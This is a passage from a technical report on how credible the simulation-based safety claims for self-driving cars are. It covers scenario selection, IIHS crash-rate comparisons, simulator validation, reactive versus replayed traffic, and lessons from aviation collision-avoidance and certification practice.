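A company can improve its score by narrowing the operational design domain so that difficult situations no longer count. Of the 39 responder reruns in the Chandler study, for example, nine involved a vehicle turning left across the path of Waymo's car as it drove straight on, and three involved a car hitting it from behind. Those 12 include every collision that the software failed to avoid, so leaving them out would raise the score from 82% to 100%, with 27 reruns still in the study. A narrow domain is legitimate if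 the real cars stay inside it, as Waymo's did with the 45 mph limit. But it is an abuse to draw the boundary around the successes after seeing the results, or to leave out the restriction when advertising them.

Repeated runs give a company another opportunity to select favorable results. Suppose a system avoids a certain collision in 80% of runs, and the company runs the simulation five times. If the company reports only the best result, it has a 99.97% chance of showing a success. If it reports only the worst, the chance is 33%. In Chandler, all five runs had the same outcome, so the choice made no difference, but Waymo's rule would have counted against Waymo if the outcomes had varied. Discarding runs because of simulator faults can have the same effect as reporting the best one, if engineers look for faults only when a run ends in a collision.

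Deciding when to stop based on the results also produces false successes. If a company compares its system with an equally good driver, tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level after each of ten equal batches, and stops as soon as it finds one, it will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time. Half of these false findings will favour its system.

The crudest way to choose scenarios is to show one out of many. Aurora makes thousands of variations of a single scene, which is sensible engineering. But a company whose system failed in half of 1,000 variations could still release 500 impressive videos, so a video is useful mainly as an illustration of results the company has reported in full.

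Researchers in medicine face the same temptations, and often register their trials publicly before they begin. A company could do this for a simulation study by publishing, before the first run:

- the source of the scenarios, the dates they cover and every reason for leaving one out
- the software version, and whether engineers have already used any of the scenarios to improve it
- the number of runs for each scenario, and how the results will be combined
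- what counts as success, and when the study will stop

Whoever runs the simulations should afterwards account for every run, including those they discarded. Scanlon and colleagues met much of this standard, but they published their inclusion rule together with the results. Registering the rule in advance would have proved that it came before the results.

Registration doesn't stop a company from choosing a rule it expects to favour its product. To prevent this, someone outside the company should choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the software is final, because engineers can tune a system to a known list. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging a system on their small set of crashes alone would risk fitting its design to those cases. An outside firm reconstructed the Chandler crashes, but Waymo set the rule, ran the software and reported the results. Claims Journal (2021) noted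 that the paper was not an independent assessment.

### What real crash rates add

Crash rates from real driving avoid the problem of choosing scenarios, because they include whatever the cars encounter and cause. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, a Bloomberg feature published in January, Zipper (2026) answered that we don't know. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, published a study that answers part of the question.

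*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report tiny scrapes that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. When in doubt, they counted the crash against the automated car.

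This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), an earlier Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, instead dealt with the reporting problem by adding an estimate of the crashes that humans don't report. According to Teoh and colleagues, it found that Waymo's rate was 55% lower.

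The IIHS study is good evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer ordinary crashes than people driving in the same areas. But Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and might have been in another five. None of these was fatal, so they don't contradict the Chandler reruns. They do show that a perfect score in the initiator role doesn't mean the software never starts a crash.

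Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with under 8% of the human ones. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this because they had no mileage figures by speed limit, but they did exclude motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate at the time. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

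The 68% cannot validate the 82% from Chandler, because they measure different things. The first compares two crash rates, and the second is the share of other people's crashes that the software avoided. In the million-conflict example, a driver exactly as safe as the humans has the same crash rate, a reduction of 0%, yet avoids 97.5% of their crashes. The software also differed, since the Chandler reruns used the February 2021 version and most of the miles in the IIHS study date from 2024.

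The two studies can be compared on one point, which is how well the software avoids being hit from behind. In the simulations, it did nothing to prevent these collisions. On real roads, Waymo's rate of being hit from behind in two-vehicle crashes was 40% lower than that of human drivers. That is a smaller reduction than for most other common types of crash, and the confidence interval includes zero reduction. This is roughly what we would expect from the simulations, but the real-world figure comes mostly from minor crashes.

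The real-world data are still too limited to show much about fatal crashes. Waymo had none in the study period, but it would have had only about 1.1 in its 50 million miles at the rate of human drivers in the same areas, who were involved in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of recording none. Even a fatal crash rate 2.7 times the human one would be consistent with Waymo's record at the usual 95% level.

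## Showing that the simulator is good enough

For some time, there will be too few real crash records to settle questions about fatal crashes, so companies will keep using simulators to answer them and will have to show why people should believe the results.

A simulator that is good enough for one question may not be good enough for another. One that predicts very well how a car holds its lane at 60 mph may be badly wrong about its stopping distance on a wet street, because lane-keeping never takes the tyres near the limit of their grip. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, therefore defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". A company that calls its simulator validated tells readers little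 unless it also says which uses it was validated for.

The kind of error that matters also depends on the use. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, when it fails only in simulation. An engineer hunting for faults can tolerate some false alarms. When the real car is compared with a simulated human driver after a crash, the dangerous error can be in the simulated human's result. If the simulator's brakes are too weak, the simulated human hits the pedestrian too fast, while the real car's impact speed comes from its own recorder and is unaffected, so the car looks better than it should.

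### Three separate checks

Verification means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. A car travelling at 12 metres per second (27 mph) and braking at 7 metres per second squared should stop in 10.3 metres. If the program gives 11 metres, it has a bug, even if real cars do take 11 metres to stop.

A program without bugs can still be imprecise, because simulators move time forward in small steps. Zhang and colleagues used steps of a twentieth of a second in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. At 12 metres per second, a car covers 0.6 metres in one step. In the earlier example where a driver with a one-second response hits the pedestrian at 13 mph, braking one step late adds about 1.6 mph to the impact speed. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it adds 0.3 mph. The longer step was short enough for Zhang and colleagues, who were comparing video images, but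 it could decide a dispute about impact speed. An analyst can check for this by halving the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

Validation needs new observations, because engineers routinely adjust a simulator until it fits the data they have, and a good fit to those data is then little evidence that the simulator is accurate.

Error estimation means working out how wrong the simulation's result could still be. Under the EU rules, manufacturers are to consider errors in the input data, the model's parameters and the model's structure, and to estimate their combined effect on the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that repeating the simulation reduces random variation but doesn't remove systematic errors like these, so ten thousand runs with the wrong tyre model give a very precise wrong answer. They also warn that two simulators may give matching results that both differ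 from what happens on the road.

### Why matching the crash is not enough

Reproducing the original crash is a necessary but weak check on a simulator, though companies often present it as proof that the simulator works. Different simulators can reproduce the same crash and still give different results when the crash is rerun with something changed.

In the invented crash from the start of this report, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 metres per second, and the car hits them at 24 mph. If the recorder had saved the two speeds but not when the driver began to brake, the two simulators in the table would fit the evidence equally well.

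| | Strong brakes, slower driver | Weak brakes, quicker driver |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate | 6.8 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| Original driver's response time | 1.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| Impact speed in the original crash | 24 mph | 24 mph |
| Rerun with a driver who responds in 0.5 seconds | Stops 3.4 metres short | Hits at 11 mph |

The original driver braked over the last two or three metres, which is too short a distance to tell much about the brakes. The alert driver has 14 metres in which to brake, so an error in the simulated braking that hardly affected the crash determines the outcome of the rerun. A braking test with the same model of car on the same road would show which simulator is right.

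The validation tests should therefore vary whatever the rerun changes about the crash. If the rerun changes the response time, the simulator should correctly predict the results of track tests in which braking starts at various distances from the obstacle. If the rerun changes the approach speed, the tests should cover both the speed in the crash and the speed in the rerun.

### Sensors, brakes and tyres

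Published research offers limited help with claims about impact speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or the software's perception of its surroundings, 96 compared driving behaviour or paths, 37 compared vehicle dynamics and 34 compared safety outcomes such as collisions. Only four reported braking as a measure, though another 17 entries for acceleration may include it. Three studies covered all four areas, and 80% of the 235 released no code, data or other test material. A company whose claim depends on braking will probably have to do its own tests.

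Sensor realism matters whenever the simulation includes the software that interprets camera images. If the simulated car takes a different path from the recorded one, its cameras view other vehicles from angles that were never recorded, and the simulator has to fill in the missing sides. *RECAST* (2026) reports a test that ran the same driving software through the same scenes and backgrounds, changing only how the other vehicles were drawn. The software avoided a collision in 22% of runs with one drawing method and in 63% with another, which the researchers had designed to show vehicles completely from every side. The estimated difference is imprecise (95% confidence interval 26 to 56 percentage points), but even 26 points could change a system's result from fail to pass. Real drives would be needed to show which score is closer to the truth.

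*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared simulation with real driving. In pure software simulation, the driving system often failed where the real vehicle succeeded, or the reverse. Putting a physical vehicle into a virtual world reduced the errors in steering and braking, but the images were still artificial. The closest match to real driving came from a mixed method, in which a real vehicle drove in the real world using its own sensors and the computer added only the obstacles. This method suits crash testing well because it avoids the danger of hitting real obstacles.

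Braking and steering share a tyre's grip, so straight-line braking tests can't show whether a simulator gets braking during a swerve right. Suppose a tyre can provide 8 metres per second squared in total. A driver who uses 5 of that to swerve has about 6.2 left for braking, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A simulator that allows the full 8 for braking during the swerve will overstate what the driver can do. Anyone simulating drivers who brake and swerve together, as some runs of Waymo's NIEON model do, needs track tests of the combined manoeuvre.

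### Log replay and reactive simulation

In log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, while in reactive simulation they respond to it. Readers can't tell from the usual label "closed-loop" which method a company used. *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, describes a closed-loop test in which the simulator updates what the tested car sees, but the other road users stay on recorded paths.

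Replay can make the tested car look worse than it is. Suppose a recorded car drove through a junction at 12 metres per second without braking, with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed. In the rerun, the tested car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a pedestrian and stops. The recorded follower keeps going and hits it at 12 metres per second (27 mph). A real driver who responded in one second and braked equally hard would have stopped 3 metres short. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that when the tested car departed from the recording, log replay produced many collisions that road users controlled by learned, reactive models mostly avoided.

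Replay can also make the tested car look safer than it is. Suppose that in the recording a car travelling at 20 metres per second changes lanes, moving in 20 metres ahead of a driver doing 25. The driver reacts after a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and settles at 20, 12.5 metres behind. The tested car reaches the same spot at the same speed but waits three seconds before moving over. In the replay, the driver behind has already slowed for a lane change that hasn't happened, so the tested car has a 12.5-metre gap to move into. In reality, the driver would have had no reason to brake, and the gap would have shrunk to 5 metres. If the tested car had pulled out anyway, the driver would have hit it at a relative speed of about 11 mph while still reacting. Good software would notice the approaching car and stay in its lane, but the replay doesn't test whether the tested car's software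 would do so.

Simulator errors that make the car look too safe are harder to catch, because nothing in the results looks wrong. In Waymo's Phoenix study, Schwall and colleagues modelled another person's reaction only where the two paths overlapped. That rule would catch a simulated follower who drives into a stopped car but miss a simulated driver who brakes for no reason, because those paths never overlap.

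There is still a good argument for replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive road users but tests with replay, because otherwise the score would mix the tested car's performance with the accuracy of the traffic model. In the stopping-car example, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond instead of one still hits the car, at 14 mph. The reactive simulation avoids replay's obviously false assumption that other drivers don't respond, but somebody has to justify the response time it uses.

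Many tests have used simple rules to control the other drivers. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces these rules with a model learned from data and reports more realistic and more varied behaviour. But drivers that look realistic may still react poorly. In *ReactSim-Bench*, some models that imitated recorded traffic more closely were worse at avoiding the tested car once it left its recorded path. They had learned from recordings in which the car never left that path. An analyst can run the event with replayed traffic and with several plausible reaction models. If all the runs give the same verdict, the choice between them doesn't matter. Otherwise, readers need to see all the results.

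### Simulated drivers who crash for no reason

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) showed how badly a plausible driver model can fail. The model learns from a recording how much a driver cares about speed, lane position and distance from other vehicles, and then drives accordingly. Other researchers had designed it to help automated cars predict what the people around them will do. Siebinga and colleagues took drone footage of lane changes on German motorways and fitted a separate copy of the model to each lane change. They then ran each copy in the lane change it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the neighbouring vehicles would go.

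| What happened | Human drivers | Model drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes safely | 100% | 40.2% |
| Stayed in lane | 0% | 18.1% |
| Hit another vehicle | 0% | 26.7% |
| Left the road | 0% | 15.0% |

Of the 3,279 model drivers, 41.7% crashed or left the road in what should have been the easiest possible test. The researchers had dropped another 2,302 lane changes because the fitting procedure failed on them. However, they had the model plan only a fifth of a second ahead, which is too short for good driving, and newer models learn in other ways. The figure therefore shows the risk of relying on untested driver models, but it doesn't estimate how often current ones fail.

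The study's point about measurement applies to new models too. A simulated driver who sideswipes the car in the next lane may still be close to the path the human took, so the driver can score well if the validation report gives only the average error in position. Siebinga and colleagues therefore first check whether the model did the same thing as the human, and only then how closely it matched the details.

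Drivers in simulated crashes can be unrealistic in another way. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that alter ordinary traffic until a collision happens. In real crashes, people brake harder as the impact approaches, but in crashes from two existing programs, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the tested car. A car that fails to escape these vehicles may still cope well with real drivers, who usually try to avoid it. The paper's own program reproduces the braking much better, partly because it was built to copy the timing of real crashes.

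### Learned world models

Driving world models, the video-generating networks described at the start of this report, can replace the whole simulator. In their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested the models' counterfactual predictions against a known correct answer. They built short scenes in CARLA, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and ran each one three times:

1. The car follows its original path and the event happens. This run stands in for the recording of a real drive.
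2. The car accelerates, slows or stops, while everything else repeats exactly. This run is the correct answer.
3. The car makes the same change, but the event never happens.

A prediction scores 1 if it matches the correct answer and 0 if it matches the run without the event. Over 186 cases, the models Vista and DrivingWorld averaged 0.38 and 0.31 when they received only the new path and the footage from before the change, so their videos were on average closer to the run without the event. When they also received the rest of the recording, shifted to the new viewpoint, their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

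The researchers then supplied the wrong footage. Footage from half a second too early brought the scores back down to about 0.4, so the timing of the evidence mattered. Footage of a similar event from a different case scored 0.62 and 0.64, almost as high as the right footage, although the images matched the correct answer far less closely. The main score therefore measures whether the right kind of event appears, and a model could do well on it while showing the wrong car. Anyone using such a video to assign blame would need a stricter measure.

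Both models were trained on other footage and might do better on real roads than on CARLA's graphics. But the test was also easier because the other vehicles followed scripts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that over longer periods their method would share the flaw of log replay, where a pedestrian who would have stopped for a slowing car keeps walking. They say that using it to assess liability would require road users who react. They also note that Waymo has shown its own world model simulating a recorded drive along a different route, but they did not test that model.

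Realistic video is a poor guide to whether a world model can be useful here. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) compared Vista with a newer model, Epona, on 400 clips of real driving. Vista scored better on two standard measures of video realism, but its video showed the commanded manoeuvre 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing. On average, Vista's path stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded one for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2 seconds. A rerun that starts early enough to test a driver's caution can easily last longer than 3.2 seconds.

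These models learn mostly from normal driving, in which people seldom brake as hard as they can or swerve across a lane. Rerunning a crash requires simulating exactly those actions. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of proof for a world model, from video that looks real to measured agreement between simulated and real outcomes, and would accept its results as safety evidence only at the top level. Both models reached the second level, which requires the video to respond to the car's actions but doesn't require the response to be correct. The scale is new, and researchers still lack some of the tools for testing its upper levels.

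### How much proof to demand

Thorough validation is expensive, and a simulation that helps engineers choose what to test next needs less of it than one that replaces the test. Several fields have written credibility frameworks, which are rules that require more evidence when the stakes are higher.

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam using a model based on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller. Under the standard, analysts rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on factors including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the qualifications of the people involved. Decision-makers see these ratings alongside the result, so they can tell when a precise number comes from a poorly validated simulation.

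ASME V&V 40, published in 2018 by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for medical devices, starts from the question the simulation has to answer. The analyst then decides how rigorous each check must be by judging how much the decision depends on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. For example, a simulation that picks which size of heart stent to test in the laboratory needs only modest checking, because the test will reveal a mistake, while a simulation that replaces the test needs far more.

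The EU rules use the same two considerations, the consequences for human safety and the influence of the simulated results, to sort simulation tools into three groups. Some need a full credibility assessment, some need one if the assessor thinks so, and the rest need none. For a full assessment, the manufacturer has to

- explain its assumptions and where they limit the tool
- choose a tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality, and justify it
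- show that the tool meets this tolerance in scenarios covering as much as possible of the conditions in which it will be used
- estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins where needed
- keep the exact version of the tool that produced the results.

The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of the complete tool. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, partly to prepare for unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, but did not change the requirements for virtual tools. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. It also includes requirements for validated virtual testing, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) describes the credibility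 criteria as strict.

The frameworks depend heavily on the company's honesty. The EU rules set no maximum error, so the manufacturer proposes its own tolerance, and the authority may run physical tests but isn't required to. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) finds that the five approaches to credibility it examines all rely largely on what the model's supplier reports about itself. These approaches also assess models one at a time, although a driving simulator combines many models. A sensor model and a brake model can each pass even if their delays add up to a serious error.

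These approval rules don't cover statements to the press. By their logic, though, Waymo's 14 mph figure for Santa Monica would need a full assessment, because it came entirely from a model and Waymo's safety chief cited it to a Senate committee that was considering how to regulate such cars.

### Which difference survives?

Suppose a manufacturer runs 20 track tests in which a car brakes for a dummy. It predicts each impact speed in advance, and the predictions are off by up to 3 mph in either direction. It then claims that its system hit a pedestrian 2 mph slower than a human driver would have in one crash, and 8 mph slower in another. The table shows how large each difference could really be.

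| | Claimed difference of 2 mph | Claimed difference of 8 mph |
|---|---|---|
| System's speed recorded, human's simulated | −1 to 5 mph | 5 to 11 mph |
| Both speeds simulated, with unrelated errors | −4 to 8 mph | 2 to 14 mph |

A claimed benefit of 8 mph is large enough to show that the system did better than the human, although the true benefit could be as small as 2 mph if both speeds are simulated. If the claimed benefit is only 2 mph, the human might have done better than the system.

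The manufacturer might reply that the errors are related. If the simulator's brakes are slightly weak, both simulated cars hit too fast, and much of the error cancels when one speed is subtracted from the other. This argument is reasonable, and the manufacturer could test it on the track by programming a robot driver to brake at two different moments and comparing the measured difference in impact speed with the predicted one. If the predicted difference were consistently within 1 mph of the measured difference, the 2 mph claim would stand.

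The 3 mph limit is only the largest error in 20 tests, and the chance that one more test of the same kind would exceed it is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The tests provide no limit for a crash unlike them, such as one on a wet road when the tests were run on a dry track.

Waymo's Santa Monica claim compares a recorded speed of just under 6 mph with a simulated speed of 14 mph, so it would still hold if the simulator were off by 3 mph. But even a very accurate simulator would not settle the dispute over the human's approach speed, because the analyst chooses that speed.

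## How aviation uses simulation before approval

Before airlines could use collision-avoidance systems, public bodies chose the test situations, the simulated pilots and the measures of success. Waymo, by contrast, chose its own comparison after the Santa Monica crash, when it already knew the outcome.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, which reply to its radio signals. If a collision could occur within about half a minute, it tells the crew to climb, descend or level off. Its successor, ACAS Xa, gives the same kinds of instruction but looks them up in large tables, which engineers computed in advance by assigning penalties to near collisions and to various kinds of alert. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which supports air traffic management across Europe, describes TCAS and ACAS Xa as the only such systems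 currently mandated there.

### From radar tracks to random encounters

Collisions are too rare for accident records to show which collision avoidance system is better. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) estimates that over roughly ten years in Europe, the installed systems prevent about two collisions and one still happens. Engineers therefore compare systems using an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft come near each other.

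Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used one to test a TCAS upgrade for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had built the model. The method has four steps:

1. Search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close. Lincoln Laboratory found 393,077 such encounters in 24 million flight hours from 2007 and 2008.
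2. Measure how often each combination of altitude, speed, turn, climb rate and miss distance occurs.
3. Draw new encounters at random from these statistics, each lasting about a minute. Espindle and colleagues drew 500,000, sampling some kinds more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for this.
4. Fly every encounter in a simulator with and without the system, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

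The run without the system is the counterfactual. Chludzinski (1999) calls it the "planned encounter" and defines it as "what would have happened if TCAS were not present".

Some crews in the radar recordings were already following TCAS alerts, which complicates this baseline. If engineers left those manoeuvres in, the run without the system would include part of the system's benefit. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of an alert wherever the aircraft had transmitted a record of it. Lincoln Laboratory had no such transmissions when it built its model.

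EUROCONTROL also moved the simulated aircraft closer together. TCAS and ACAS Xa give only vertical instructions, so chance determines whether two aircraft that are already close miss each other horizontally. For its safety tests, EUROCONTROL took the statistics of encounters that came within half a nautical mile and set the horizontal distance below 500 feet. Every simulated encounter could then become a near collision if the vertical gap closed.

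### The risk ratio

The risk ratio compares the two sets of runs:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Suppose 100 near collisions happen without the system. With the system, 8 of them still happen, and 3 new ones happen in encounters that would have ended safely. Engineers call the 8 unresolved and the 3 induced. The risk ratio is 11/100, or 0.11, so the system reduces the risk by 89%. An analyst who reran only the original 100 encounters would miss the 3 induced near collisions and get 0.08.

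Counting induced cases can reverse a comparison. A rival system that leaves 5 of the original 100 unresolved and induces 7 more has a ratio of 0.12, which is worse, but on the original 100 alone it scores 0.05 and looks better. The Chandler reruns began with human crashes, so they correspond to the score on the original 100.

Induced near collisions account for much of the risk in some of Espindle and colleagues' results. When both aircraft carried the older TCAS version 7.0 and one crew ignored it, the unresolved part of the ratio was 5.36% and the induced part was 4.49%. Counting only unresolved near collisions would have left out almost half of the remaining risk. The table gives the full ratios for version 7.0 under two encounter models.

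| Encounter | American model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both crews respond | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.9% | 23.1% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.5% | 23.1% |

The software is the same in both columns, so a risk ratio describes a system in a particular airspace. Espindle and colleagues point out that 60% to 75% of the aircraft in American encounters were flying level, compared with 35% to 55% in Europe, and TCAS predicts height less accurately when an aircraft is climbing or descending. This explains only part of the gap, because the American model's ratio against climbing or descending aircraft without TCAS was 16.1%, well below the European 23.1%. The European data, from radars in southern England and France, also included a larger share of traffic near airports, and the two models differ in structure.

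The near-collision rate also depends on how often aircraft encounter each other, so airspace with a lower ratio can still have more near collisions. American aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours and European aircraft every 432, while the chance that an encounter would become a near collision without TCAS was about the same. If every encounter were with an aircraft that lacked TCAS, the American near-collision rate would be about four times the European rate, even though the American ratio is lower.

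### Checking the model and the system

Espindle and colleagues checked the American model against 10,702 aircraft tracks from real TCAS alerts. These tracks had not been used to build the model. Below 18,000 feet, 60% to 70% of the aircraft were flying level, close to the share in the model. This is proper validation, but it tests only one feature of the model, and the tracks came only from busy airport areas.

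EUROCONTROL built a newer European model from over 12 million hours of radar data. It compared the simulated encounters with real ones and with an older model, then gave samples to Lincoln Laboratory and the French company Egis Avia, which ran them in their own simulators. EUROCONTROL also ran ACAS Xa on recorded encounters, and the results conflicted with the model's on one measure. ACAS Xa caused 39% more departures of over 300 feet from the planned path than TCAS did in the recorded encounters, but 24% fewer in the model's. EUROCONTROL preferred the recorded data, which left less room for distortion. It also warned against trusting the model's results for departures of over 600 feet, even though some were statistically significant.

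ACAS Xa did better than TCAS on the main safety test. Without either system, the simulated encounters included 3,835 near collisions. There were roughly 190 with TCAS version 7.1 (a risk ratio of about 4.9%) and roughly 140 to 160 with ACAS Xa (between 3.7% and 4.2%).

EUROCONTROL concentrated on finding measures on which ACAS Xa was worse, and wrote that it was not trying to prove the system better. It found worse performance at middle altitudes, between about 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. It devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million safety encounters to this combination and established the difference with over 99% confidence. The remaining risk was very small with either system, so the overall result still favoured ACAS Xa.

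A European research programme, SESAR, had written acceptance criteria in 2015. One that it considered essential required at least 95% of very close encounters to trigger an instruction to the crew. In the radar data, TCAS gave no instruction in 2 of 86 such encounters and ACAS Xa gave none in 13, so ACAS Xa failed the criterion. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting ACAS Xa, because the aircraft in those cases were converging very slowly and the simulations showed no harm to safety. Expert groups had also accepted the missing instructions in exchange for fewer alerts overall. Setting a criterion in advance should prevent evaluators from waiving it after seeing the results, but EUROCONTROL published the failure and its reasons, so readers can judge the decision.

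Encounters drawn at their natural frequency can also contain too few examples of a rare, deadly pattern. In July 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. Reversing TCAS's first instruction might have prevented the collision, but the system failed to do so. Espindle and colleagues report that European modelling had exposed this weakness in early 2000, and that the FAA was still assessing new software to correct it in 2009.

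Engineers now also run encounters designed to be difficult. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) used a set from the FAA's Fast-Time Encounter Generator, a stress-testing model. Such tests are good at exposing faults, but they can't give a realistic risk ratio because they contain too many hard cases.

### The pilot in the simulation

The standard simulated pilot waits five seconds after the first instruction, then changes the aircraft's vertical speed at an acceleration of 0.25 g. Real pilots don't always respond this way. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites data on 80,955 encounters near large American airports in which TCAS's first instruction was to climb or descend. Crews responded in 62% of them. In a smaller European sample covering all types of instruction, crews ignored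 the first instruction or did the opposite in 10% of cases, and responded too weakly in another 31%.

Validation studies usually allow for this by assuming that one crew always responds and the other does so with some probability R. The near-collision risk is then

R × (risk if both respond) + (1 − R) × (risk if one ignores the instruction)

This omits encounters in which both crews ignore TCAS, where it can't help, so the risk ratio is 100%. The table applies the formula to the American ratios for version 7.0, then adds the missing case, assuming each crew decides independently.

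| Chance that a crew responds | Ratio if one crew always responds | Ratio if both may ignore TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 62% | 4.7% | 20% |

The 20% figure is probably too high, because crews often ignore an instruction when they can see and avoid the other aircraft. But EUROCONTROL estimates that one collision still happens for every two prevented, which also implies a much higher ratio than the 4.9% from its simulations with pilots who obey the instructions.

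The Dutch study varied pilot responses and sensor errors at random instead of using one fixed pilot. It found that pilots failing to respond raised the risk much more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa changed it. The conventional method often underestimated the risk, and by a larger amount for ACAS Xa than for TCAS, so it may overstate the newer system's advantage. However, the study used a development version of ACAS Xa and a limited set of encounters. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, by Londner and Moss, proposes making the chance of a response depend on the encounter, since a single average can hide risk in the encounters where pilots are least likely to respond.

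### Replacing a physical test

In certification by analysis, a manufacturer uses a computer model in place of a physical test. The practice is well developed for aircraft seats, which have to stay attached to the floor in a crash test and keep the occupant's injury risk below set limits. Testing every variation of a seat is expensive, so a manufacturer may crash-test a basic design, validate a model against the results, and use the model to show that a modified version would also pass.

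The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024) accepts certification by analysis if physical tests have validated the model, and it limits how manufacturers may use the results. Slides on the earlier guidance, the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2012), list some of the conditions. In at least some cases, such as a changed seat cushion, the model's results should match the test within 10%. The manufacturer should run the final analysis on the same hardware and software used for validation. The FAA's acceptance applies to the model's intended use.

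These conditions keep the prediction close to something engineers have measured. If a model matched a test of one seat, engineers have good reason to trust its prediction for the same seat with a new cushion, but much less reason to trust its prediction for a seat with a different frame. Even so, manufacturers had made little use of the method by 2012. According to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), one obstacle was that manufacturers did not know how much validation data they needed.

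Regulators apply a similar test to the flight simulators in which airline pilots train. An instrumented aircraft flies a set of manoeuvres, including take-offs with a failed engine, and the simulator has to reproduce the recorded speed, pitch and height within fixed tolerances. The operator repeats these checks regularly, because a software change or a worn part can stop the simulator from matching the aircraft. A qualified simulator is reliable only for the kinds of flying that the flight data cover.

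Agreement with flight data shows that the simulated aircraft responds correctly to the pilot's actions. It does not show what the pilot will do.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When either of two sensors showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

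On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. On both flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) draws on the preliminary accident reports from Indonesia and Ethiopia and on Boeing's own safety analysis.

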